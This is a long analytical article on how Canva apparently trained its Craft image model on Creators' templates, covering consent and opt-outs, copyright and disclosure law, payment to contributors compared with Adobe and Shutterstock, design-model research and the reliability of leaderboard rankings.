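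A model trained on a poster in three languages learns how the headline looks in each, but it gets the same layout three times. Repetition also makes a model more likely to copy an example closely, so engineers usually remove near-duplicates before training. Canva has not described how it filtered the templates. A Creator with twenty versions of a wedding invitation has more reason to worry about close copies than one with a single version.

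The number of designs also affects pay. If 500,000 designs shared a tenth of the yearly $66.7 million, the average would be $13.33 per design, twice the average for a million designs.

### Whether Canva used anything else

Even several million templates would be a small dataset for an image model built from scratch. Recraft, a rival maker of image models, reports training on billions of images with accompanying text in its *AB2013 Statement* (2026), published under a Californian disclosure law. That figure covers several models, so the comparison is rough, but Recraft's dataset may be about a thousand times larger. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether Canva used only templates.

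Canva probably also needed data other than templates to train Craft to understand language, though all of its training images could still have come from templates. A template's title and keywords may not describe its full layout, so engineers often have another AI model write a fuller description of each training picture. Craft's planning model also has to understand ordinary requests, which normally takes training on far more text than templates contain.

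Private designs are a less likely source, because Canva named its content library. The opt-in clause in the Terms of Use doesn't show that Canva trained Craft or any other model on users' data, though The Phoblographer took it as a sign that Canva had been training AI on that data.

Canva has a different rule for data about how people use its tools. According to the University of Edinburgh's OER Service, which advises on free teaching materials, Canva uses "general usage and activity" to improve its AI features unless the user switches off a privacy setting. This may be why one outside tracker reported that AI training was on by default. Usage records could help engineers choose good training examples, for instance by showing which menus people finish and download, but there is no evidence that Canva chose Craft's templates this way.

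### How human the templates were

The phrase "human-designed templates", which Hale used in his headline, could be true of a template that contains AI-generated material.

Canva's ban on AI-generated submissions is older than 14 January 2026, because Canva listed it among its existing rules when it revised the Contributor Agreement, but the notice didn't say when the ban began. Templates from Canva's first years were made by people, since designers then had no practical way to generate them. Good image generators became widely available in 2022, and a Creator who used one before the ban began would have broken no rule. The dates of the training templates would therefore be better evidence than the ban that people made them.

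The notice also mentions that Canva may review content with automated tools. Software that detects AI-generated pictures makes mistakes, and templates are hard to classify because a designer can generate a layout with AI and then adjust it by hand. If Canva used three million templates and 1% were AI-generated but missed by the checks, Craft would have learned from 30,000 AI-generated templates. That is probably too few to change the model much, but the description "human-designed" would be slightly inaccurate.

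It is also unclear how much AI help Canva allows, since it did not specify a limit in the January notice. The Letter Two reported in October 2025 that more creators were using Canva's AI features in their designs, which were helping the library grow. Some of this is easy to reconcile with the ban, because a designer who uses AI to remove the background from a photograph has still designed the poster herself. But if she asks AI for a complete layout and changes only the colours, most people would call the result AI-generated.

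A template arranged entirely by a person may still contain AI-generated pictures. gen-ai.news' *Canva Now Lets Users Turn Off Generative AI Features* (2026) describes Canva's library as a mix of stock imagery and contributors' uploads, and notes that AI-generated stock has spread across many such platforms. A designer might have put an AI-generated coffee cup in her menu template without knowing it. If the model that made the cup had learned from scraped photographs, Craft would have learned a little from them too, which would slightly weaken the contrast Canva draws between itself and companies that scrape.

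### The claim about photographs

The title of *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn’t Trained on Photographs* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a PetaPixel article, is probably wrong if taken literally. Canva reportedly said only that the training did not centre on photographs, and many templates contain them.

When engineers flatten a template into an image, any photograph in it becomes part of the training image, along with the headline and shapes. Canva could have prevented this by leaving out templates with photographs or by replacing each photograph with an empty box, but either would be a strange choice for a company that advertises photorealistic images from the same model. The claim is more believable if it means Canva did not collect photographs separately to train Craft.

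gen-ai.news also suggests that Canva avoids much of the legal dispute over training on photographs, because it owns or licenses the content of its template library. That is partly right, but a photographer may have allowed Canva to offer her picture for use in designs without allowing it to train a model on that picture.

### Who has rights in a café poster

A typical template might be a poster for a café, with a photograph of a coffee cup, a drawing of a croissant and a headline in a decorative font. At least four people could have rights in it: the photographer, the illustrator, the font designer and the template designer.

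The template designer chose the layout. If she is a Canva Creator, the Contributor Agreement covers AI training unless she opts out. If she works for Canva, the company probably owns the design.

The photographer's position depends on how Canva got the picture. An Element Creator has the same agreement as the template designer and can opt out separately. Someone who uploaded the picture to Pexels accepted terms that mention AI training. If the picture came from an outside stock agency, permission depends on both the photographer's contract with the agency and the agency's contract with Canva. Older contracts may not mention AI. If the photograph shows a barista, she may have signed a release that allows commercial use but predates image generators.

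The illustrator who drew the croissant is in much the same position as the photographer. But a drawing can be easier to recognise in a model's output than a photograph, because an illustrator often uses the same personal style across hundreds of icons.

The type designer probably has the weakest claim. Font licences usually cover the font file, which is software that draws the letters. A model trained on flat pictures learns from the shapes of the letters without using the file, and American copyright law generally protects the file but not the shapes. Some other countries protect the shapes as designs. It is unclear whether Canva's font licences include terms on AI training, or whether type designers can refuse it.

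The contracts can also conflict. The template designer might let Canva train on the poster when the photographer has opted out. Canva could respect her refusal by dropping the poster, or by replacing or covering the photograph. If it used the poster anyway, it would respect her refusal only by leaving her original file out of the dataset.

Canva has not said whose opt-outs it checked, and the answer could affect many templates. If 5% of Creators have opted out, each deciding independently, then checking only the template designer's choice would exclude 5% of templates. Checking the photographer's and the illustrator's choices too would exclude about 14% of posters like this one, because the chance that all three have stayed in is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. For a presentation with nine pictures by nine different people, the chance that all ten contributors have stayed in is about 60%,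 so Canva would have to drop or alter about 40% of such presentations. The real opt-out rate is unknown, but even a low one would give Canva a reason to check only the template designer's choice.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 may require Canva to disclose some of these answers. The law, in effect since 1 January 2026, makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. According to the law firm Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), it covers companies that design, code, produce or significantly update certain generative AI systems. Canva says it built Craft itself, and it offers the model to all its users, presumably including Californians, so the law appears to apply even though Canva is Australian.

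According to PlainStamp's compliance guide *California AB 2013*, the summary is due before each new release or substantial modification. For Craft, the deadline is 22 October 2026. Canva does not appear to have published a summary, though a short statement among its legal pages would be easy to miss.

A proper summary of Craft's training data would fill several gaps in what is known about it. According to the law firm Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the summary must cover the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points, any copyrighted material, and the dates of collection and first use. Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* adds that developers must disclose whether they bought or licensed the datasets, but may give the number of data points as a range or an estimate. Canva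 would also have to address synthetic (AI-made) data, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) includes in its list. That could show whether Canva used AI-written descriptions or AI-generated pictures.

The summary might still be of little use to a Creator. In *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the lawyer Warrington Parker points out that the law asks for "high-level" information without defining the term and provides no compliance mechanism. Jones Day reports that a state assembly committee worried that developers would write summaries too technical for the public to follow.

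Recraft's statement is one example of what developers publish about their training data, and it is more specific than anything Canva has published about Craft's. Recraft says it has been collecting data since 2022, uses some synthetic data, and trains on individual users' content by default. It also acknowledges using copyrighted work under fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. But it describes its sources only in broad categories, so illustrators can't tell from the statement whether their drawings are among the billions of images.

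Canva would not be the only company without a statement. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, several major AI developers had published none by early 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets without compensation. The law was evidently still in force in July 2026, when Recraft updated its statement to comply.

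### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. They fill in a European Commission form with separate sections for licensed datasets, scraped material, users' data and synthetic data. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act allows the Commission to enforce it from August 2026, two months before Canva released Craft.

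It is less certain that Craft counts as a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines include models that turn text into images if their training took more than 10²³ calculations. Canva has not published a figure for Craft, but Stability AI reported about 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips for an early version of Stable Diffusion. At a realistic 10¹⁴ calculations per second for each chip, that comes to about 5 × 10²², or half the threshold. Craft is four years newer and makes much larger images, so its training probably took more calculations and may well have passed the threshold.

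Craft produces menus, infographics and photorealistic pictures, so Canva would find it difficult to argue that the model falls under the guidelines' exception for models that do only a narrow task. It is unclear whether Canva has published a European summary. If it does publish one, the form would separate licensed templates from users' designs and AI-generated data, but Canva would not have to list individual works, so Creators still couldn't look up their own templates.

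## What counts as permission and fair pay

Canva relies on a contract to justify training Craft on designers' templates. Its critics mostly ask whether designers understood what they were agreeing to and whether they earned enough from it. Both sides can be right, because a valid contract doesn't guarantee informed consent or fair payment. Even if Canva published a full list of the templates it used, a designer who found hers there would still have to decide which of these standards to use in judging whether Canva had wronged her.

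For a valid contract, Canva has to show that it told Creators about the AI terms and that the law treats what they did next as acceptance. It doesn't have to show that they read or liked the terms. Informed consent is more demanding, because a designer would need to know that Canva planned to build a model that makes finished designs, understand how long her work would influence it, and agree when she could have refused without losing much. Fair payment is a separate matter, since people can knowingly accept a bad price, and a company can pay generously for work that its maker never agreed to supply.

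### Changing a contract by notice

In contract law, silence generally doesn't count as acceptance. In the English case Felthouse v Bindley (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard nothing more. The court held that the nephew's silence didn't make a sale. Australian and American courts start from the same principle, so Canva's claim to a licence would be weak if it rested only on Creators' failure to answer a notice.

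But besides staying silent, most Creators left their templates in the library and kept collecting royalties, which courts can treat as acceptance. In Empirnall Holdings v Machon Paull Partners (1988), the New South Wales Court of Appeal held a property developer to a contract with its architects that it had never signed. The developer had let the architects carry on working and paid them. It was bound because it knew the terms, had a reasonable chance to reject them and still took the benefit of the work.

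A Creator who read Canva's 2023 notice and kept publishing is in much the same position as the developer. The designer with forty old wedding invitations, who never opened the notice, is in a better position. Canva would argue that she had a chance to refuse. She could reply that her royalties were still for downloads, and that accepting them didn't show what she thought of AI training.

Canva's argument is stronger if a Creator's original contract allowed the company to change the terms by giving notice, as many platforms' contracts do. Even then, how Canva gave notice matters. In Douglas v. US District Court (2007), an American appeals court refused to hold a telephone customer to terms that the provider had changed by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. A dispute over Canva's licence could therefore depend on how the company contacted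 each Creator, and an email would be much better evidence of notice than a page in the help centre.

Australian law also lets courts strike out unfair terms in standard contracts with small businesses. Since November 2023, a small business has meant one with fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in turnover. A freelance designer could well qualify, though a hobbyist might not. The legislation's examples of terms that may be unfair include one that lets only one party change the contract. The opt-out would help Canva defend its terms, because it let Creators refuse AI training and still keep their templates in the library.

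Canva at least asked Creators to accept terms about AI, while its rivals relied on clauses they already had. Adobe's (2024) stock library contract gives the company a perpetual licence to use contributors' work for several purposes, including "developing new features and services", and Adobe maintains that its existing terms allow it to train Firefly, its family of generative models. Shutterstock (2024), another stock library, relies on a similar clause.

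*Creator Rights in the Age of AI*, a campaign page by the photo agency Diversity Photos, calls such wording a hidden dagger. The agency argues that photographers took the clause to be about promoting their work, because the whole passage was about promotion. Adobe's text doesn't entirely support this reading, because it lists new features as a separate purpose from marketing. But judges also consider what reasonable people would have understood when they made the contract, and few photographers who signed up in 2015 would have had image generators in mind. Canva's licence is probably safer than Adobe's, but only for Creators who saw the notice.

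### Which country's law applies

New South Wales law most likely governs the Contributor Agreement. Canva has its headquarters in that state, and chose the state's law and arbitration there in its terms for people who test unfinished AI features. Those terms don't cover Creators, so this is an inference.

A choice of Australian law might not settle every legal question for designers in other countries. Adobe has separate contributor terms for residents of Germany, which suggests that a contributor's country can matter a good deal. EU law entitles authors who license their work to "appropriate and proportionate remuneration". It is unclear whether a designer in Berlin could use that rule against an Australian company under an Australian-law contract.

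Few Creators are likely to find out. Canva's terms for testers rule out class actions and require both sides to keep the arbitration confidential. If the Contributor Agreement has similar terms, a designer would have to bring and pay for her own case, and couldn't learn from anyone else's. In the petition *Adobe Used Creator Work to Train AI Without Consent*, a contributor to Adobe's library describes costs of $24,000 to proceed with a dispute and estimates of more than $100,000. This is only one side's account, but a designer seeking a few hundred dollars in AI royalties would have little reason to spend that much.

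### If the licence failed

Canva's licence could be valid for most templates but not all. A Creator may never have received a notice, or Canva may have overlooked an opt-out. A photographer whose picture appears in a template may have licensed it only for use in designs. In those cases Canva would need an exception to copyright, and which exceptions apply depends on where the copying took place.

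Canva has not disclosed where it trained Craft, and the location can decide a legal case. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that the training had happened there.

Canva's legal position would be weakest if it trained Craft in Australia, where it would have little to rely on apart from its contracts. Australian law has no general fair use rule, only exceptions for particular purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. In October 2025 the government also ruled out an exception for text and data mining, the use of software to copy and analyse large collections of material.

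It would have a better chance in the United States, where judges deciding whether a use is fair consider its purpose, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models in June 2025 and ruled for the AI companies on training, but for different reasons.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for building a library from pirated copies, and Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. In *What does the biggest AI copyright payout in history actually change*, May (2026) considered the settlement less reassuring for creative workers than it sounds.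 Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it was trained on.

Canva would prefer Alsup's reasoning, because Canva got the templates from the designers themselves and so has no problem with piracy. Chhabria's reasoning is more dangerous for Canva, because Craft makes posters and menus for the same customers, on the same website, as the templates it learned from. While a novelist has to argue that readers might one day choose AI-written novels, a Template Creator might be able to show from her own monthly figures that people stopped opening her menus after Craft came out.

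However, she couldn't simply point to the training fee she had missed. Both judges rejected that kind of loss as circular, since an author is owed a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful. Trial judges' rulings don't bind other courts, so another judge could disagree with either of them.

The makers of image models are still disputing the same question in court. On 12 October 2026, ten days before Canva released Craft, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 licensed car photographs, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). They argue that the training was fair use, that the photographs' owner sued too late and that the models' outputs copy only a photographic "look". Canva could make a similar argument about layout. Copyright protects a particular poster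 but not the idea of putting the discount in large type and the address at the bottom, and ideas like that may be what Craft most needed to learn from templates.

Fair use would help Canva less against a Creator who had opted out, because it is a defence to copyright infringement and she could also claim that Canva had broken its promise not to train on her work. American courts disagree about when to allow contract claims that are really about copying, but a written opt-out would give her a better case than most artists have had against AI companies.

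The European Union's rule resembles Canva's. Companies with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, including commercial AI training, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Lawyers still disagree about what counts as an express reservation, particularly for work on the open web, where the reservation is supposed to be machine-readable. A Creator who filled in Canva's form has a simpler case because she told the company directly.

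European law therefore also lets companies treat silence as permission, and it doesn't make them pay for the mining. Critics can still call Canva's default unfair, but they would struggle to show that it is unlawful in Europe, at least for designers who never objected.

### What rival stock libraries do

Adobe has no opt-out, so a contributor who objects to AI training can only take her work down. Under the 2024 contract, she must give 90 days' notice before removing more than 100 items or 10% of her work, whichever is greater, within any 90-day period.

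Adobe pays contributors a yearly Firefly bonus, and paid the fourth on 17 September 2026. The bonus depends on how much of a contributor's work Adobe considered for training over the previous year and how many licences that work sold. Canva's formula seems to combine similar things, since Adams named contribution and use. But Adobe calls its bonus discretionary and makes no promise about future years, whereas Canva promised monthly payments for as long as it uses the work. Adobe hasn't published the amounts, but some are presumably very small, because it lowered the minimum withdrawal for recipients from $25 to $1 for three months.

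Shutterstock began selling datasets for AI training in July 2021 and added an opt-out in January 2023, three months after it announced a partnership with OpenAI. The opt-out covers only future datasets. According to Shutterstock (2023), about 1% of contributors had used it by November 2023. Canva has published no such figure, and its rate could be very different. As with Canva's default, a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that contributors approved. Some may have seen no point in opting out after the first datasets had been sold.

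Shutterstock is more open than Canva about how it calculates contributors' pay. Contributors receive an average of 20% of what customers pay for a dataset, divided according to how much of each person's material is in it. The fund that pays them also receives earnings from AI images that customers download from Shutterstock.

The payments per image are tiny. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reported an estimate by Robert Kneschke, the German photographer who also sued LAION. He found a median payment of $0.0069 per image, or $6.90 for 1,000 images, and multiplied the median by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library to get about $4.24 million. The total is rough, because a few high payments could pull the average well above the median, and not every image was necessarily in a dataset.

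Canva's Creators may earn much more per item. The lowest figure in the earlier illustration, 67 cents per template per year, is almost a hundred times Kneschke's median. But the 67 cents depends on a guess about the AI share of Canva's fund, and a good template usually takes longer to make than a stock photograph.

### A certificate for consent

Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies AI models whose makers had permission to use their training data. Its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, used to work at Stability AI. He told VentureBeat that writers and painters had always known other people would learn from their work, but had never expected AI systems to learn from it and then compete with them at scale. His argument applies well to a designer who uploaded templates to Canva in 2021, but less well to one who joined in 2026, when the Contributor Agreement already covered AI training.

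When Fairly Trained launched its certificate, it said that companies that rely on fair use cannot get it. *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, owned by the developer, or explicitly provided for training under a contract with someone who has the rights. Developers must also check their suppliers' rights and keep records of the data they used.

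Craft might meet the standard for permission, because templates by Canva's staff probably belong to the company and Creators' templates come with a contract that covers AI training. But the standard requires work to be "explicitly" provided for training, and a designer who uploaded wedding invitations to earn royalties, and then missed a notice, did not obviously provide them that way.

Canva's use of other AI models could also prevent Craft from being certified. Fairly Trained applies the same rules to any outside model a developer builds on and any model it uses to generate synthetic data. If Canva had another company's AI write descriptions of its templates, and that AI had learned from scraped text, Craft would probably fail certification even if the designers were willing to have their templates used.

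Canva does not appear to have obtained a certificate for Craft. Cost is not a serious barrier, since a company of its size would pay $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. Creators cannot examine Canva's contracts and records now, but an application would let an independent body do so without making them public.

Even a Fairly Trained certificate wouldn't settle whether creators should be included by default. In *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*, Fairly Trained leaves open whether an opt-out is enough or creators need to opt in. It also accepts a licence from a stock library without requiring that each photographer be asked. Diversity Photos is stricter and wants creators to actively agree before anyone trains on their work instead of being enrolled automatically, a standard that Canva, Adobe and Shutterstock all fail to meet.

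| | Default | Right to refuse | Basis of payment | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Included | Yes, by form or privacy setting | Contribution and use; no public formula | $200 million over three years, probably including ordinary royalties |
| Adobe | Included | No opt-out | Yearly discretionary bonus, based on work considered for training and licences sold | None |
| Shutterstock | Included | Yes, for future datasets | Share of dataset sales, by volume of work | 20% average royalty rate; outside estimate of $0.0069 per image |
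| Fairly Trained certificate | Developer needs a licence or other rights | Depends on the licence | Not part of the test | None |

*How three companies and one certification scheme treat the people whose work trains AI models.*

Canva does better than Adobe on the right to refuse and worse than Shutterstock on explaining the pay. Its record is respectable by the industry's low standard.

### What would make the pay fair

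Fairly Trained certifies consent and does not assess payment, on the theory that creators who must give permission can ask for money and credit in return. This may work for a record label with lawyers. But an individual Creator can only accept or reject a standard contract, so her consent does little to show that the pay is fair.

One way to judge the price is to estimate what an outside buyer would pay. Shutterstock's datasets have a market price because AI companies buy them. Canva trained its own model on its own library, so there were no sale proceeds to share. If another AI company would have paid $100 million for the same templates, Creators would get $20 million at Shutterstock's 20% rate, or $6.67 for each of three million templates. Canva might well have paid more than that already.

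The Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to a fair price for templates. At its rate of roughly $3,000 per book, three million templates would cost $9 billion, more than twice Canva's yearly revenue. But Anthropic was paying for pirated copies, and American law allows large fixed damages for works registered in time. Canva obtained its templates lawfully, and few designers are likely to have registered theirs.

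Creators may care more about the income they lose. The poster designer in the earlier example, whose monthly income falls from $500 to $250 as people turn to Craft, would need $250 a month to be no worse off. A few dollars per template per year could match the market price and still leave her far short, unless she had hundreds of templates. There is a reasonable case for Canva to pay more than the market price, because it sets the royalty rules, owns the competing model and decides how prominently to show users the model and the templates.

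Creators also need to know how long the money will last. Under its quality standards, Canva compares how much approved work each Creator adds over three months with what similar Creators add. The designer with the old wedding invitations, who has added nothing since 2021, could therefore lose her place in the programme, and it is unclear whether she would keep the AI royalties.

### Who the indemnity protects

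Canva also offers an indemnity to eligible customers on Canva Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. The indemnity protects them if someone makes an intellectual property claim over content they designed with Canva's Magic Studio AI tools. It is unclear whether this protection extends to Craft.

An indemnity moves the cost of a lawsuit from one party to another. Suppose a hotel chain on the Enterprise plan generates a poster, and a photographer sues because the coffee cup in it closely resembles one in her photograph. If the indemnity applies, Canva bears the cost of the claim and the hotel can keep advertising. The photographer gains nothing, except perhaps a defendant with more money. She still has to prove her case, and she may face Canva's lawyers instead of the hotel's. Canva's own Creators are among the people most likely to bring such a claim, so the indemnity partly protects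 customers against them.

Companies offer these promises because large customers ask for them. When Shutterstock surveyed its enterprise customers, more than 60% ranked a guarantee of safe commercial use as the most important criterion in choosing an AI platform. Contributors have no comparable bargaining power, and they sometimes have to protect the company instead. Adobe's contract requires contributors to indemnify the company and its users against claims arising from their work, and lets Adobe deduct what they owe from their earnings.

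Most Canva users have no such cover. Canva treats the café owner on a free account as the owner of her AI-generated menu, but it gives her no warranty and accepts no liability for how she uses it.

The University of Edinburgh's OER Service noted this difference in its advice on free teaching materials. It told staff to keep Canva's AI output out of those materials because of the "legal uncertainty" about it. The caution makes sense because anyone may copy and adapt the materials. If a lecturer's worksheet contains an infringing picture, every school that reuses the worksheet could also be infringing, and an indemnity for one Enterprise customer wouldn't cover the others.

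The advice predates Craft, and the service's objection to partners' models may not apply to it. But the service also set a stricter test, accepting AI output only if the provider confirms that it came from a model trained on copyright-cleared content "with creator's consent". Canva can cite its contracts as evidence of copyright clearance. Whether Craft meets the consent requirement depends on whether the university would treat a designer's failure to reply to a notice as consent.

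## Whether the templates explain what Craft produces

The templates very likely taught Craft a lot about layout and text, which supports Creators' claim to a share of its earnings. They explain less well its portraits and landscapes, which did best in public voting. Canva does not appear to have published a test that separates the effect of the templates from everything else that went into the model, so the available evidence comes from how such training works, research on similar models and the votes.

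### How a template can teach a model to design

A template file records the designer's decisions about each layer's position, size and place in the stack, and, for text, the wording, font, type size and colour. The table shows an invented café menu, 1080 pixels wide and 1920 high.

| Layer | Distance from left, from top | Width × height | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0, 0 | 1080 × 1920 | Cream rectangle |
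| Photograph | 0, 0 | 1080 × 640 | Coffee cup on a wooden table |
| Heading | 90, 700 | 900 × 130 | "Harbour Café", bold serif, 110 pixels, dark brown |
| Drinks | 90, 900 | 640 × 720 | Nine drinks, plain type, 48 pixels, aligned left |
| Prices | 790, 900 | 200 × 720 | Nine prices, same type, aligned right |
| Band | 0, 1720 | 1080 × 200 | Brown rectangle |
| Address | 90, 1790 | 900 × 60 | "12 Quay Street, open from 7", 36 pixels, white |

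*An invented café menu, as its layers might record it. All measurements are in pixels.*

A simple program can turn these layers into a written plan without guessing, and the plan contains a lot of design knowledge. For example, the photograph fills the top third of the page, and the heading is more than twice the size of the drink names. The lists of drinks and prices start at the same height, so each price sits beside its drink, and all the text stays 90 pixels from the sides.

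With only a flat image of the menu, engineers would need a caption. A typical one might be "a café menu with a photo of a coffee cup and a list of drinks", which fits thousands of menus. An AI model that processes images could write a fuller caption with estimated positions, but the font would still be a guess, and the caption would miss anything hidden behind another layer or cut off at the edge of the page.

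One template can therefore provide two training examples. The first pairs a short request, such as "a simple menu for a harbourside café", with the plan. A planning model trained on many such pairs learns to write plans for new requests. During training, the model predicts each plan piece by piece, and the training process adjusts it whenever a prediction differs from what the designer did. After training on enough menus, the model will usually put prices to the right of the drinks.

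The second pairs the plan with the finished picture, and it trains the rendering model. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MRT*, set out the mathematics for a different design model, which they built at Canva Research. They mix each design with random noise:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

Here z₀ is the design in compressed form, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.25 the mixture is three quarters design and one quarter noise. The model receives the mixture and a description, and predicts the difference between the design and the noise. Training penalises the square of its error. If the plan puts the heading 700 pixels down and the model starts drawing it at the top, the error is large, so over many rounds the model learns to follow the plan.

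Much of this is inference in Craft's case. Canva has described what a plan covers, but it has not said whether a plan is a list of coordinates or an ordinary paragraph, whether Canva derived the plans from template layers, or where the matching requests came from.

The earlier model makes the inference more likely, though, because its development shows that Canva's researchers know how to get training text out of layers. For that model, Tang and colleagues took the typography directly from the design files and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, write the overall descriptions.

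### What research on layered designs has found

Researchers have used templates this way for years, starting with much smaller collections. In 2021 Kota Yamaguchi published a dataset of about 23,000 templates from Crello, a Canva competitor now called VistaCreate, and it became a standard resource for the field. Earlier systems also split the work into planning and drawing. *OmniPSD* (2025) describes two of them, COLE and OpenCOLE, which plan a design, render it layer by layer and then edit it. A third, Graphist, writes the layout as structured text, much like the café menu's table.

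A model that already understands pictures and language may need surprisingly little data to learn layout. *Rethinking Layered Graphic Design Generation with a Top-Down Approach* (2025) describes a system trained on 39,233 layered designs. In one exercise, the researchers removed all the text from a design and had the model write suitable text and place it appropriately. They made four training examples from each design, 156,932 in all, and the training took 36 hours on eight A100 chips. That is 288 chip-hours, compared with roughly 150,000 for the early version of Stable Diffusion. In the researchers' examples, the results looked more harmonious than those of Ideogram 2.0, a commercial image generator, and users could edit the layers.

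The system learned how to arrange things from the 39,233 designs, but not how to draw them. For the images themselves, including the coffee cup, it used reference pictures from Flux, a general image model.

Canva researchers Tang and colleagues used more than 10 million layered designs containing over 43 million different layers. That is about ten times as many designs as were used for ART, a leading model of the same kind from 2025. They say the designs came from one of the world's largest design platforms, presumably Canva, that professional designers made them all, and that the licences cover AI training. If the platform is Canva, the company has far more usable designs than the 500,000 templates Sacra counted, and "millions" is a believable figure for Craft.

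Layered designs also contain information that a flat image lacks. More than 60% of the designs in the study contained something that runs past the edge of the page, such as a plate only half visible on a menu. The file still holds the whole plate, so the model can learn to generate complete objects that a user can move. In a user study of splitting pictures into layers, people preferred the model's results to those of Qwen-Image-Layered, a rival system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Canva's model was also 10 to 100 times faster. The researchers report that enlarging both the model and the dataset improved the results.

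This is the best evidence that Canva's designs can improve an AI model, but it comes from a model other than Craft. That model produces layers instead of a flat image, and its 20 billion parameters were first copied from Qwen-Image, a general image model that Alibaba had trained. The researchers had 10 million designs available but still chose to start with a model that had learned from other pictures. By contrast, Canva says it trained Craft from scratch.

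A newer comparison supports the same conclusion. *ProtoDiffusion* (2026) tested a model that generates layered designs against FLUX.2 [klein], a small general image model. It scored both on FID, which measures how much the overall statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The design model scored 66.41 and the general model 86.84. This is fair evidence that specialised models produce images that look more like real designs. But the two models differ in structure as well as training, so the gap can't be attributed to the training data alone.

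PosterCraft, a 2025 system, is evidence against overstating the importance of layers, because it apparently learned poster design without ever seeing a layered file. Its developers took an existing Flux model and trained it only with flat images, using two million images of rendered text, then 100,000 high-quality posters, and then preferences between competing outputs. Craft also went through preference training. PosterCraft had no separate layout plan, and its developers reported clear gains over open models in text accuracy and layout.

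Together these results make it very plausible that millions of templates improved Craft's layouts. They don't show that templates alone are enough, since PosterCraft, Canva's layered model and the system trained on 39,233 designs all relied on general image models for their knowledge of pictures. If Craft really learned everything from templates, its training differed from that of all three.

### What Canva's designers and the public preferred

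In Canva's internal test, designers and researchers judged more than 25,000 pairs of images. With that many independent votes, chance alone would move a win rate by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. But Canva does not appear to have published how often Craft won, which models it was compared with, what the requests were or whether the judges knew which model had made each image.

Canva used professional designers' feedback to tune Craft, and designers also judged these pairs. If the two groups were the same people or had similar taste, a good score would partly show that Craft had been tuned to please its judges. That is useful for a product, but it isn't independent evidence of quality.

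The public results come from DesignArena, a website where people vote between AI outputs without knowing which model made them. According to DesignArena's *Methodology*, the site sends each user's request to four randomly chosen models. The user picks the better of two outputs, then the better of the other two. The user then compares the two winners with each other, and the two losers with each other. A fifth vote decides between the two models that have one win each. All five votes count equally.

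The site then estimates a "strength" for each model with the Bradley-Terry method, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests. If Craft has strength 2 and a rival has strength 1, Craft should win 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds, of their contests. The algorithm adjusts the strengths until they fit the recorded wins. Beating a strong model therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The published rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so a model twice as strong as another is about 120 points ahead.

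Craft debuted as the fourth-best image generation model, according to Canva's figures in 송's report. It ranked first of 87 models for people and portraits, first of 85 for landscapes and nature, second for abstract images and patterns, and fourth for products. Canva also said its research group had become the second-ranked lab in image generation. If the site ranks labs by their best model, the three models ahead of Craft must all come from one competitor.

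These are good results for a company's first release under its own name. But Open Magazine, which 송 cites, advised readers to treat them as the company's claims and not as a universal measure of ability.

Another reason for caution is that the placings were reported without vote counts. DesignArena leaves models with fewer than 50 comparisons out of its main charts, and typically labels a model preliminary until it has about 200. A model that wins half of 200 votes has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or roughly 50 rating points. At 50 votes, the margin is about 100 rating points. Several models could change places within margins that large.

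New models may also have an advantage. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study that found the Bradley-Terry ranking method could be accurate when every model had the same number of comparisons, but that uneven numbers could make a newer model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a method from e-sports, gave more consistent results. Craft had just joined the site when Canva announced its placings, so it may well have had fewer votes than older rivals. The ranking also changes with each new vote or model, so a placing from October may not hold in December.

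The categories are a bigger problem for the argument about templates than the margins are. Portraits, landscapes, patterns and products usually need little or no text, so Craft's placings in these categories don't show whether it can line up nine drinks with nine prices, which is the kind of skill that templates should have improved most. Canva's most impressive public results are therefore for pictures that templates seem least suited to teach.

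### Why a model trained on templates is good at photographs

The site's operators reportedly said that Craft wins most often on photorealistic product shots. This is compatible with its fourth place for products, because rank also depends on how often rivals win. For example, Craft could win 65% of its product contests and still come fourth if three rivals won more often, and it could win only 60% of its landscape contests and come first if no rival did better.

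It is unclear how Craft, which reportedly learned mainly from posters and menus, makes convincing photographs. JJ Fiasson, Canva's head of generative AI, also praised its images of people and landscapes, so Canva regards them as a strength rather than an accident.

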